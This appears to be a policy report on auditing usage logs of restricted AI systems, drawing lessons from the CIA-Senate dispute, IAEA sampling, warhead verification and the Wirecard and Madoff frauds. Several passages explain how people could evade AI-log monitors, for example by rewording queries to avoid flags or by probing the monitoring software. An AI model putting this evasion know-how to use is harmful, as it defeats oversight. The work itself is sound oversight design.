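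Some agencies argue that they need not answer GAO because the requests came from Democrats, who do not chair the committees. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) attributes this account to GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez. The argument looks legally weak, since the comptroller general may evaluate a programme on his own initiative. But it is shrewd, because the lack of a committee's backing helped defeat the case against Cheney.

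GAO describes the problem more mildly. Emmanuelli Perez told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need", and officials said that agencies have resisted under presidents of both parties. In its annual report for 2024, GAO complained of delays at President Biden's Department of Education. But GAO does not count how many of its audits run into refusals, so nobody knows how much worse the problem has become. Its managers have told staff to consider narrowing their requests, to track deadlines, and to involve supervisors or members of Congress when an agency fails to respond. As far as is publicly known, GAO has responded to refusals by negotiating with agencies and reporting the refusals instead of suing.

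GAO has also had no permanent head since Dodaro's term ended. The last time Congress looked for candidates, its commission took more than a year. This time, Heckman (2026) reported in November in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, members had 24 hours to find names, a process leading Democrats called a "sham". The president cannot dismiss a comptroller general but does nominate one, so an administration tired of GAO's questions has an obvious interest in who is chosen.

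### The CIA's reading room

The intelligence committees can read records that GAO cannot, and the Senate committee made full use of this access in its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. In 2007 the committee learned that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of interrogations two years earlier. The agency told the committee that written cables described the same events, and the committee's staff began reading them. The staff's findings led the committee to vote 14 to 1, in March 2009, to review the whole programme.

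Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the access arrangements in a Senate speech on 11 March 2014. The committee wanted the documents sent to its own secure offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, offered instead to put them on computers at a CIA-leased building in northern Virginia. The CIA had good reasons to want them there, since the cables contained the names of its officers and of countries that had hosted its prisons. It was also offering the committee much more operational detail than it usually shared.

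The committee agreed, on conditions that it and Panetta set out in letters in 2009. The CIA would supply a stand-alone computer system, with a network drive for the committee that was separate from the CIA's networks. The only CIA employees with access to the drive would be the computer staff who maintained it, and they could not share what they saw with colleagues unless the committee allowed it. Anything the investigators wrote there would belong to the committee. The CIA expected to review any CIA material before the investigators took it away.

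The CIA also chose which documents to provide. It hired contractors to read every page several times and remove anything irrelevant or possibly covered by executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain advice confidential. Feinstein objected that the CIA was showing secrets to outsiders to protect those secrets from investigators who already held clearances. The committee received 6.2 million pages, without an index. The CIA held back more than 9,000 other documents while the White House considered whether they were privileged, and the committee never got them.

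The investigators worked almost entirely from these records. Because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal inquiry, the CIA would not compel its officers to give interviews, and the committee's Republicans withdrew from the study. The CIA and the Republicans later complained that the investigators had never heard the officers' side. The committee replied that it could use transcripts of interviews that the CIA's inspector general and others had conducted at the time. Records made during the events are probably better evidence of what happened than memories several years old, but they are worse evidence of why it happened.

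### Documents that disappeared

In May 2010 the investigators noticed that they could no longer open some documents they had already seen. By Feinstein's account, CIA staff at the building first denied removing anything, then blamed the computer contractors, and then said that the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. CIA personnel had in fact withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. The CIA apologised, and the White House renewed its commitment to the arrangement.

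The committee caught the removals because its staff happened to remember the missing files, but by then three months had passed since the first removal. A signed list of the delivered files, with a digital fingerprint for each, would have let staff detect missing or altered files with a simple automatic check, provided the list was kept where the CIA could not edit it.

A set of drafts later called the Panetta Review caused more trouble. CIA employees had written them for their director to summarise the documents going to the committee. The investigators found them in 2010 with the search tool the CIA had installed for them. Feinstein said the committee did not know whether the CIA had provided the drafts deliberately or by mistake, or whether a whistleblower had provided them. At some point most of the drafts, too, vanished from the system.

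The CIA's internal review became important in 2013, when the agency formally disputed many of the study's conclusions. According to Feinstein, the review had agreed with some of them. Committee staff had printed part of the review's drafts, blacked out some names and locations, and carried the pages to a safe in the Senate without having the CIA check them first. Feinstein defended this by pointing out that the CIA had destroyed videotapes and had removed documents in 2010. The CIA regarded the drafts as privileged internal advice that it had never agreed to share, and believed the staff had broken the rules on removing documents.

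### The search of January 2014

When CIA officials realised that the committee might have the review, they suspected a security fault in the search tool and searched the system to find out how the investigators had obtained the document. John Brennan, by then the director, told Feinstein about the search on 15 January 2014. The search had included the committee's side of the network, which held its drafts and internal messages. The CIA's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the committee's staff had committed a crime.

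The CIA's defence had some merit. Someone appeared to have obtained documents across a boundary in a classified system that the agency was legally responsible for securing. Most organisations would investigate that. But the people under investigation were investigating the CIA, and the search could show its officials which evidence the committee had noticed and what it planned to write.

The CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the committee's drives or caused others to do so, according to a one-page summary the agency published in July 2014. The three specialists showed a "lack of candor" in interviews. After Brennan ordered a halt, security officers who did not know of his order ran a keyword search across the investigators' emails and read some of them. The criminal referral rested on inaccurate information.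 Brennan, who had publicly dismissed the accusation of hacking in March, apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side.

Brennan then appointed a five-member accountability board, which included three CIA officers and was chaired by Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator. The board published its conclusions in January 2015 and recommended no discipline. It believed that the employees had not acted in bad faith, and that the CIA and the committee had never reached a common understanding of what the CIA could do if it suspected a security breach.

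The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the inspector general asked whether the access was proper, while the board asked whether individuals deserved punishment for it. The 2009 letters made clear that the drive was for the committee, but they do not seem to have covered a suspected leak through the CIA's own software. That gap might excuse looking at the drive, but not misleading the inspector general about it afterwards. The director appointed the board, and most of its members were CIA officers, so it was poorly placed to persuade the committee that the agency had judged itself fairly.

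In December 2014 the committee released a summary of its findings, about 500 pages long, after months of negotiation with the CIA and the White House over what to black out. The full study, of more than 6,000 pages, remains classified. The committee negotiated even though the Senate's own rules allowed it to vote to publish material over the president's objection, a power that no private auditor of an AI company has.

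### Who runs the auditor's computers

The committee had cleared staff, years to work, millions of pages and the constitutional standing to demand them, but an administrator employed by the CIA could still open its drafts and remove its evidence. The promise that computer staff would not share what they saw depended on the staff themselves, who answered to the agency under investigation. The committee learned of the 2014 search from Brennan and had not detected it itself.

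A custodian of a restricted AI system that invited auditors onto its premises would have the same power. Even without reading their notes, it could tell from their searches whom they suspect. If an auditor looked up one chemist's queries and then the director's approvals, the director could prepare an explanation or delete records before the auditor asked about them.

The alternative is to give the auditor separate machines, run by the auditor's own administrators or by a third party that both sides accept. The custodian can still guard against hazardous content escaping by controlling the building and inspecting whatever leaves it, without reading the auditor's drafts. If the custodian's engineers must repair the system, the auditor should receive an automatic record of each login, sent to a computer outside the custodian's control.

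None of this settles what happens when the custodian believes the auditor has seen something they shouldn't have. The letters of 2009 apparently relied on goodwill to resolve such disputes, and by 2014 none was left. An access agreement could name someone independent, such as a retired judge with the right clearance, to freeze the disputed files and examine them while neither side had access. The agreement would have to name this person before the audit began, because once a dispute arises each side will want a rule that favours it.

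## Nuclear inspectors: random samples and measurements that hide the secret

The Senate's investigators spent years trying to read everything the CIA gave them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures a random sample of the material and calculates in advance how likely the sample is to expose a diversion. An auditor of a restricted AI system could use this method almost unchanged. Arms-control researchers have also designed devices to check a warhead without revealing its design, but these are harder to adapt to text.

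### How many fuel assemblies to check

A country declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Each plant's operator writes the list of material and controls the building, but the inspectors choose which items to measure.

Nuclear inspectors start from the smallest diversion of material that matters. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists the agency's "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. These are 8 kg of plutonium or, for low-enriched uranium, a common reactor fuel, 75 kg of uranium-235. In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235 each, so a country would have to replace at least 15 of them with dummies to get 75 kg.

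The inspectors also choose a detection probability, which is the chance that they find at least one of the dummies. The IAEA aims for 90% with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can be used directly in a bomb, and 50% with low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first.

Call the number of items N, the number of bad ones D, the sample size n and the accepted chance of missing them all β. If the inspectors choose at random, any particular bad item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all D escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

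n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

For the fuel assemblies, N is 100, D is 15 and β is 0.5, so n comes to 4.5 and the inspectors check five.

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. It treats each bad item's chance of escaping selection as independent, but inspectors never pick the same item twice, so each bad item that escapes makes the next slightly less likely to escape. The formula therefore tends to overstate how many items inspectors need to check. The exact detection probability is 56% with five assemblies and 48% with four.

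### Ten improper queries in a million

The same formula applies to the custodian whose 200 staff make 1,000,000 queries a year. The table shows how many records an auditor would have to read for a given chance of finding at least one improper query.

| Improper queries in the log | 20% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 | 950,000 |
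| 10 | 22,000 | 67,000 | 206,000 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 6,900 | 22,800 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 690 | 2,300 | 3,000 |

If there are ten improper queries and the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, β^(1/D) is 0.05^(1/10), or 0.741, so the auditor must read about 259,000 records. At a minute each, that would take two people a year and expose them to about a quarter of the system's dangerous answers. A sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. A sample of 498, the size of the Justice Department's FBI-wide sample of searches labelled as foreign, would have about a 0.5% chance.

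Small samples are much better at ruling out widespread misconduct than isolated misconduct. An auditor who reads 3,000 random records out of a million and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,000 of the million are improper. That might satisfy a regulator worried about sloppy habits, but not one worried about a single employee designing a weapon.

Nuclear inspectors can tolerate small samples because losing one fuel assembly does not give anyone a bomb. Usage records have no agreed significant quantity. If one answer could be enough to cause a disaster, D is 1 and the auditor has to read nearly everything. If the misuse would take at least 100 queries, reading 29,500 records is enough. The custodian and the auditor would have to agree on D before the audit, probably with advice from people who know how much help someone trying to make a weapon needs.

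The formula also assumes that all items matter equally. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally not quite true even of nuclear material, since items in the same group differ in weight. Queries differ far more in importance, since most of the million are probably about routine work and a handful could matter more than all the rest.

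### Reading the suspicious records first

An auditor can improve the chance of catching misconduct by looking where it is likely. The IAEA has moved toward this approach. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency used to plan inspections around each facility's characteristics, but increasingly considers the broader situation in the country.

Suppose software flags 20,000 of the million queries because of their subject or time of day, and eight of the ten improper queries are among them. An auditor who reads a random half of the flagged records has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one improper query. Reading 10,000 records chosen at random from the whole log would give a chance of about 10%.

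But a director who knows what the software flags can word all ten queries to avoid being flagged, and an auditor who reads only flagged records will find none of them. The IAEA plans for this kind of opponent by calculating the detection probability for whichever diversion its inspectors are least likely to catch, as Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. They also show that planning inspections separately for each type of material can leave a gap. In their example of an enrichment plant, which uses invented but realistic figures, the country's best way to avoid detection was to take a fifth of a bomb's worth from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, which inspectors would have caught only 11.2% of the time.

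Auditors should read both flagged and randomly chosen records. An auditor who reads 10,000 flagged records and another 10,000 chosen at random from the rest still has about a 10% chance of catching someone who knows exactly how the flags work. The random sample also shows what the flags miss, and only that sample lets the auditor estimate how common misconduct is across the log.

### Sampling by query or by user

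The auditor could choose people instead of queries and read everything those people asked. Each of the 200 staff makes about 5,000 queries a year, so reading a year of records for ten people means reading about 50,000 queries.

If one employee made all ten improper queries, the auditor has a 5% chance of choosing that employee. Reading 50,000 queries chosen from the whole log would give a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If ten different employees made one improper query each, either method has a roughly 40% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would have to read the records of 190 people to have a 95% chance of including a lone culprit.

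Sampling by query therefore looks better, but only if the auditor can recognise an improper query without seeing the person's other queries. If someone worked towards a weapon in ten innocent-looking steps, a 5% sample of queries would probably include at most one of them, while that person's full records would include all ten. A sensible compromise is to sample queries across the whole log and, whenever one looks odd, read what the same person asked before and after it. The auditor could also read the full records of the few people who could do the most damage, including the director.

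### What the formula takes for granted

These calculations assume that the operator's list is complete, so the IAEA also checks the list. Its inspectors count the items, and cameras and automatic instruments continue monitoring when no inspector is there. An auditor of usage records needs similar outside evidence that the records are complete.

The custodian must also not be able to predict the selection. If it learns which 1,000 records the auditor will read, it only has to alter those. The auditor should first obtain a fingerprint of the whole log and then choose the records with random numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a later public lottery.

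Finally, the auditor has to recognise misconduct. Bevill and colleagues account for this by multiplying the probability of selecting a bad item by the probability of identifying it as bad. If the auditor recognises only half of the improper queries they read, the required sample doubles from 259,000 to about 518,000. If they recognise one in five, even reading all million records gives only an 89% chance of catching at least one of the ten. The real figure would probably be lower, since a disguise that works once will probably work again on the same auditor.

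A country secretly removing nuclear material might empty a few containers or take a little from many, so at plants that handle powder or gas, the IAEA uses crude tests on some items and precise ones on others. In Geist's example, inspectors check one group of 200 items with six quick tests that the material is there at all, three measurements with 5% uncertainty, and one laboratory analysis with 1% uncertainty. An auditor could likewise skim many queries and examine a few thoroughly, by interviewing the user and asking an expert what the answers could be used for.

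When a measurement looks wrong, the IAEA normally asks the country to explain before accusing anyone. It can then repeat the measurement, with work at the plant stopped for a recount if necessary, or ask for more access than usual. An audit agreement needs similar steps, because an odd query often has an ordinary explanation.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors may see the radiation readings from a fuel assembly but not those from a warhead, because readings that identify a warhead also reveal how it is made. An information barrier is a device that examines secret material and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The warhead's owner, usually called the host, has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged it to pass everything.

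The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a device from 1996 to 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under inspection without waiting decades for it to be converted to unclassified forms. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that every measurement method the three parties considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

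They settled on a shielded detector that would compare its readings with unclassified thresholds and display only whether each was above or below. A security circuit would disable it if anyone opened it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that the device checked only whether plutonium was present, whether there was a minimum mass of it and whether its mix of isotopes was within set limits, and that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which diversions will go undetected.

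The device had to come from the country under inspection, whose security officials would certify it. The IAEA could test it with plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail, but the same officials would certify the samples. Shea said the agency's most challenging task was to establish that the device was genuine. The project ended with that task unfinished. Shea later recalled that new administrations in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

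### Britain and Norway build one together

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, and each country built one. It had a gamma-ray detector and a box of ordinary commercial electronics, which showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red one if it didn't, then deleted the data. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains how the inspectors could check the host's box. Before a measurement, they could ask the host to swap out any module and then take it apart. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. Random sampling works here too, because a host who can't predict which modules the inspectors will pick takes a risk by rigging any of them.

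In June 2009 the two countries tried the device in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspectors. The hosts supplied all the equipment in the secure area, took the measurements under the inspectors' supervision, issued numbered notepads and reviewed every note before it left the area. The inspectors set their own glitter in glue on each seal and photographed the pattern, so that the hosts could not replace a seal without disturbing it. Unlike the Senate's investigators at the CIA, the inspectors had a room outside the secure area where they could compare the photographs using their own software.

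The device confirmed the declared material all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout. But they could not show that the object had been a bomb at the start. The two governments call this the "initialization problem" and had no technical solution to it.

A second exercise took place at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and details of how the containers were made, and that the inspectors could not work out how a host might fake a reading. By 2015 the device could check whether real plutonium had the proportion of isotopes typical of weapons. The team had also written its software twice, in a high-level programming language and in low-level assembly code, to learn which version was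 easier to check for tampering. The two governments still described the device as a research tool. They also warned that inspectors on friendly terms with their hosts could mistake trust in them for confidence in the evidence.

### Comparing two objects without measuring either

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a test that never records the secret, unlike an ordinary information barrier, which records it and then hides it. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

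In their 2012 paper, Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both of its buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into one of the two remaining buckets and the second bag into the other, and Bob counts those. If both hold 5,849 marbles, he knows that the bags matched, but not whether they held 37 marbles each or 370. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, Bob would have had a 90% chance of counting that pair.

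To verify a warhead, the host prepares detectors preloaded with the negative of the warhead's neutron image, with more counts wherever the warhead blocks more neutrons. When a neutron beam passes through an identical warhead, every detector reaches the same total, as if nothing had been in the way. A different object leaves a pattern. The inspectors need one trusted reference warhead, perhaps from a missile they chose themselves, and they decide at the last moment which detectors go with which object. A host with a fake warhead and a matching fake negative escapes detection only if the inspectors happen to pair the two. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

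Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this with aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the host has no electronics to tamper with. The researchers could confirm a pattern of cubes that matched the reference and reject patterns that differed significantly. They also calculated that if a fake has a 10% chance of passing with the wrong detectors, a host who presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference gets through a round at most 19% of the time.

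In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories describe weaknesses in the proposal. The test shows only that the objects are alike, so if the reference is not genuine, they could all be empty containers. A failed test also exposes part of the negative, so an honest host could reveal secrets because a warhead was badly aligned or the beam was the wrong strength. But the researchers thought the inspectors' last-minute choice was valuable with any detector, because it reduces the need to prove that each piece of equipment is genuine.

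### What could a green light mean for a query log?

Whether a query is improper can depend on who asked it and why, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whatever its owner intends. A device that checks only the text can't determine whether such a query is improper, and the two sides could not agree on a threshold for purpose as they can for an isotope ratio.

Pass-or-fail results suit narrower questions. A device could check whether every query had an approval with an earlier date, and whether every user was on the approved list. It could also rerun recorded queries to catch doctored answers, and show the auditor only whether each new answer matched the old one, much as the neutron test compares two warheads. The initialization problem would remain, because a pass would show that an approval existed, but not that the person who gave it had a good reason.

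Software would have to estimate a query's purpose from its wording and the user's other queries. AI models can read whole logs and would do this better than a list of forbidden words. But the custodian will want to test the software before giving it access to the records, to make sure that it leaks nothing, and anyone who can test it can also learn how to evade it. Evasion is also easier here than in warhead inspections, because an employee can reword a question in seconds and try again, while faking a warhead takes serious engineering.

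False alarms would also be a bigger problem than they are with warheads. Software that wrongly flags one permitted query in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 of the million, plus any of the ten improper ones it detected. If the software showed a single red or green light for the whole log, the light would always be red. If it instead gave a result for each query, a cleared auditor would have to read about 1,000 records to find the real cases, still far fewer than 259,000.

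The auditor would also need to know how many improper queries the software misses. To estimate this, the auditor could borrow the idea of the Trilateral Initiative's test samples and add 50 invented improper queries to the copy of the log that the software reads, without telling the custodian which they are. If the software flags 40, it probably recognises about 80% of improper queries of that kind. The invented queries would need answers that look dangerous but do not work, and few people outside the custodian may know enough to write such answers.

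## Financial auditors and bank examiners: the frauds they missed

Financial auditors can't measure a bank balance directly, the way nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium, so they read the company's own records and ask outsiders to confirm some of them. Nearly every large company goes through this once a year, under rules the profession has refined for decades. Auditors still missed several enormous frauds. Investigators later worked out which checks would have exposed them, and most of those checks were ordinary.

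### What a financial audit promises

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or lies large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) describes as a high but not absolute level. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued it, and more than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards.

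Auditors use materiality to decide which losses are too small to pursue, rather as nuclear inspectors use the significant quantity. An employee's theft of $100,000 from a company with billions in revenue will not change the auditor's opinion.

According to the standard, managers and the board are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, and auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can falsify records or override the controls that would stop others.

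An auditor checks that a company has the cash it claims by asking the bank. The auditor should find the bank's address independently, send the request and receive the reply directly, so that nobody at the company can alter either. An auditor of usage records could similarly ask a cloud provider how many hours of computing the custodian used in March. If the log accounts for only 60% of those hours, the other 40% needs an explanation. If the custodian owns its data centre, the auditor has no cloud provider to ask, although the electricity supplier might provide a rough figure.

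The company pays the auditor and can later hire a different firm. An auditor who accuses a client of forgery will probably lose the fee and, if the accusation is wrong, may face a lawsuit. Missing a fraud can damage the auditor's reputation, but most audits never become public controversies, so that risk can seem remote.

### Wirecard's money in escrow

Wirecard was a Munich company that processed card payments and was part of Germany's main share index. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, approved its accounts for years. Much of the business supposedly ran through three partner companies, which processed payments for customers that Wirecard referred to them. The Wirecard subsidiaries that dealt with these partners reported most of the group's operating profit.

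Wirecard told its auditor, EY, that the partners paid most of its share of the fees into escrow accounts, where a trustee held the money as security against the partners' losses. The best public account of the evidence is KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which covers 2016 to 2018. KPMG found bank statements for about €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For the roughly €1 billion supposedly paid into escrow, it received only letters from the trustee, who had also confirmed the balances to EY.

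Each letter gave a single balance and listed no individual payments. Every quarter, Wirecard's accountants raised the escrow balance in the books to match the latest letter, so KPMG found no discrepancies when it compared the two. The same problem could arise if a custodian hired a contractor to run its logging and took its totals from the monthly certificate that was supposed to confirm them.

KPMG did not name the trustee, but it appears to have been Citadelle, an accounting company in Singapore. Between March 2016 and April 2018, Citadelle's director, R Shanmugaratnam, used 13 letters to falsely tell Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion in escrow, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). In January 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and James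 O'Sullivan, a British businessman who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half. Both men said they would appeal. The prosecution described O'Sullivan as the middleman between Shanmugaratnam and two Wirecard executives, according to Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024), the director of a second Singapore company signed seven letters at Shanmugaratnam's request without checking the company's bank account. He did not know what the letters were for and did not ask.

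An auditor should trust a confirmation only as much as the person who gives it. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed the trustee's reliability or finances. More importantly, the confirmation came from the trustee rather than the bank, whose own statements would have shown whether the money was there.

### What KPMG could not verify

In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate accusations that the *Financial Times* had been publishing, based on leaked spreadsheets and whistleblowers. KPMG chose its own steps and worked both at Wirecard's premises and at its own offices, but it depended on Wirecard and Wirecard's business partners for nearly all the records.

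Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all, and it repeatedly postponed interviews with important employees. Almost all the documents it delivered were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. The company said that its management board kept no minutes, and its list of the board's resolutions omitted at least one. The managers never signed the final letter KPMG requested, vouching for the information they had provided.

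The trustee resigned in the last quarter of 2019, the quarter in which KPMG was hired, and stopped answering Wirecard's requests. KPMG could not get statements from the bank that had supposedly held the money. Wirecard appointed an Asian law firm as the new trustee on the old trustee's recommendation, and the money supposedly moved to two other banks. Statements from those banks showed accounts in the law firm's name, each with an opening deposit of €1,000 followed by a transfer. None of the statements mentioned Wirecard.

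KPMG's staff then visited the banks. On 4 March 2020, a branch employee at one of them said that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. About two weeks later, both banks apparently sent EY written confirmations, and EY passed scans to KPMG. KPMG still wanted the department that normally handles such requests at each bank to reply to it directly, because a branch employee can be mistaken or bribed. KPMG was told that the pandemic had delayed these replies.

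KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 from a platform that Wirecard controlled. The totals differed from the partners' statements by no more than 0.017%, and KPMG's unfinished analysis had found no significant reason to doubt the data. This matters to an auditor of AI usage records because agreement between a large, detailed log and another document from the same source shows only that someone kept the two consistent.

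KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partners' revenues existed. This was accurate, but it left Wirecard free to choose its own interpretation. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard told investors that the revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit, an assurance KPMG had explicitly declined to give. An auditor who reports "could not verify" should probably also say, in the first paragraph, what evidence a cooperative company could have produced.

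Some of the documents were forged during the investigation. According to sources cited in *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (The Irish Times, 2022), the former head of accounting had admitted forging papers KPMG had asked for. The papers concerned a €50 million payment that had supposedly come from an escrow account. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

The fraud collapsed in June 2020, when the two banks told EY that the confirmations were fake and EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. On 22 June, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report* by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). An auditor's question to a bank therefore eventually exposed the fraud, but KPMG never received the earlier bank's answer to the same question for any of the three years it examined.

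Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It also took action against five individual auditors, and another seven gave up their licences, which ended their disciplinary cases. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reported that the firm was fined €500,000 and barred for two years from taking on new public-interest audit clients, though it could renew existing contracts. The regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted negligently or intentionally, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

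### The new fraud standard

The revised ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For most companies that means the accounts for 2027, which auditors will sign in early 2028. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 240* gives the same effective date for Britain's revised version.

Under the previous version, auditors could accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The revised requirement omits that reassurance and requires them to investigate further if something makes them doubt a document. The IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), lists several other changes. Auditors must learn how the company's whistleblower programme works. They must design tests that do not favour evidence supporting management's claims,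 and before finishing they must reconsider whether they have enough evidence about fraud. If they find or suspect fraud, they must understand every instance well enough to judge its effect on the audit before setting aside any that are clearly inconsequential. For listed companies, the standard also encourages auditors to describe their most important fraud-related work in the published report.

These rules might have helped at Wirecard, where the warning signs included a trustee of unknown reliability and public accusations from whistleblowers. But they would not have guaranteed that the auditors contacted the bank, because international standards still let auditors decide whether they need outside confirmation and from whom. The older rules already required scepticism, so the effect of the new ones will depend largely on whether regulators punish unsceptical auditors before a company collapses.

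### The records Madoff's examiners never requested

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme until he confessed in December 2008. He told clients that he was investing their money in shares and options, but he paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. By then, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had examined or investigated his business five times. In August 2009, the SEC's inspector general published an account of what went wrong, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

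The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. Its staff had the legal power to demand records, spent time in his offices and questioned him under oath, but they never verified his trades with an independent third party.

The simplest way to check on Madoff was to ask the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of who holds most US shares. In 1992, SEC examiners looked at depository records, but they got them from Madoff. The inspector general thought there was an excellent chance that records from the depository itself would have exposed him then. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulatory body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the replies would take too long to review. In 2005, examiners asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said he had made through it. The institution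 replied that there had been no activity in the period, and the examiners did not follow up.

In May 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the depository. He later told the inspector general that he had thought the scheme was finished, because the investigators only had to check the account. They never obtained its records, which would have shown that he held only a tiny fraction of the shares listed on his clients' statements.

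The inspector general blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and too narrow a focus. One team looked mainly at whether Madoff was trading ahead of his clients' orders, largely because that was what it knew best. EY at least faced a company that made evidence hard to get, whereas the SEC's staff needed nothing more from Madoff once they had the account number.

### Who finds fraud

Whistleblowers supplied much of the evidence against Wirecard, and an outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff. Tips seem to matter in most frauds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

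| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| External audit | 2% |
| All other ways | About 27% |

More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition since 1996.

The survey's figures describe solved cases that reached a fraud examiner, and no one knows how well these represent other frauds. Each examiner described the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 2,402 of 10,276 responses were usable, and ACFE left out cases in which the examiner was not reasonably sure who was responsible. Most respondents were in-house investigators, and only 2% were external auditors.

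The 2% for external audit also looks less damning given the kinds of fraud in the sample. About 90% of the cases involved employees stealing or misusing assets, with a median loss of $100,000, which is immaterial to a large company's accounts. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that external auditors mainly look for. The frauds that external auditors did find had a median loss more than three times that of the whole sample.

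Frauds at large companies are a fairer test because they are closest to auditors' job. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at big US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and industry regulators, such as those for energy or health care, also exposed more cases than auditors did. Auditors did better than in the ACFE survey, but they were still far from the main source of discovery.

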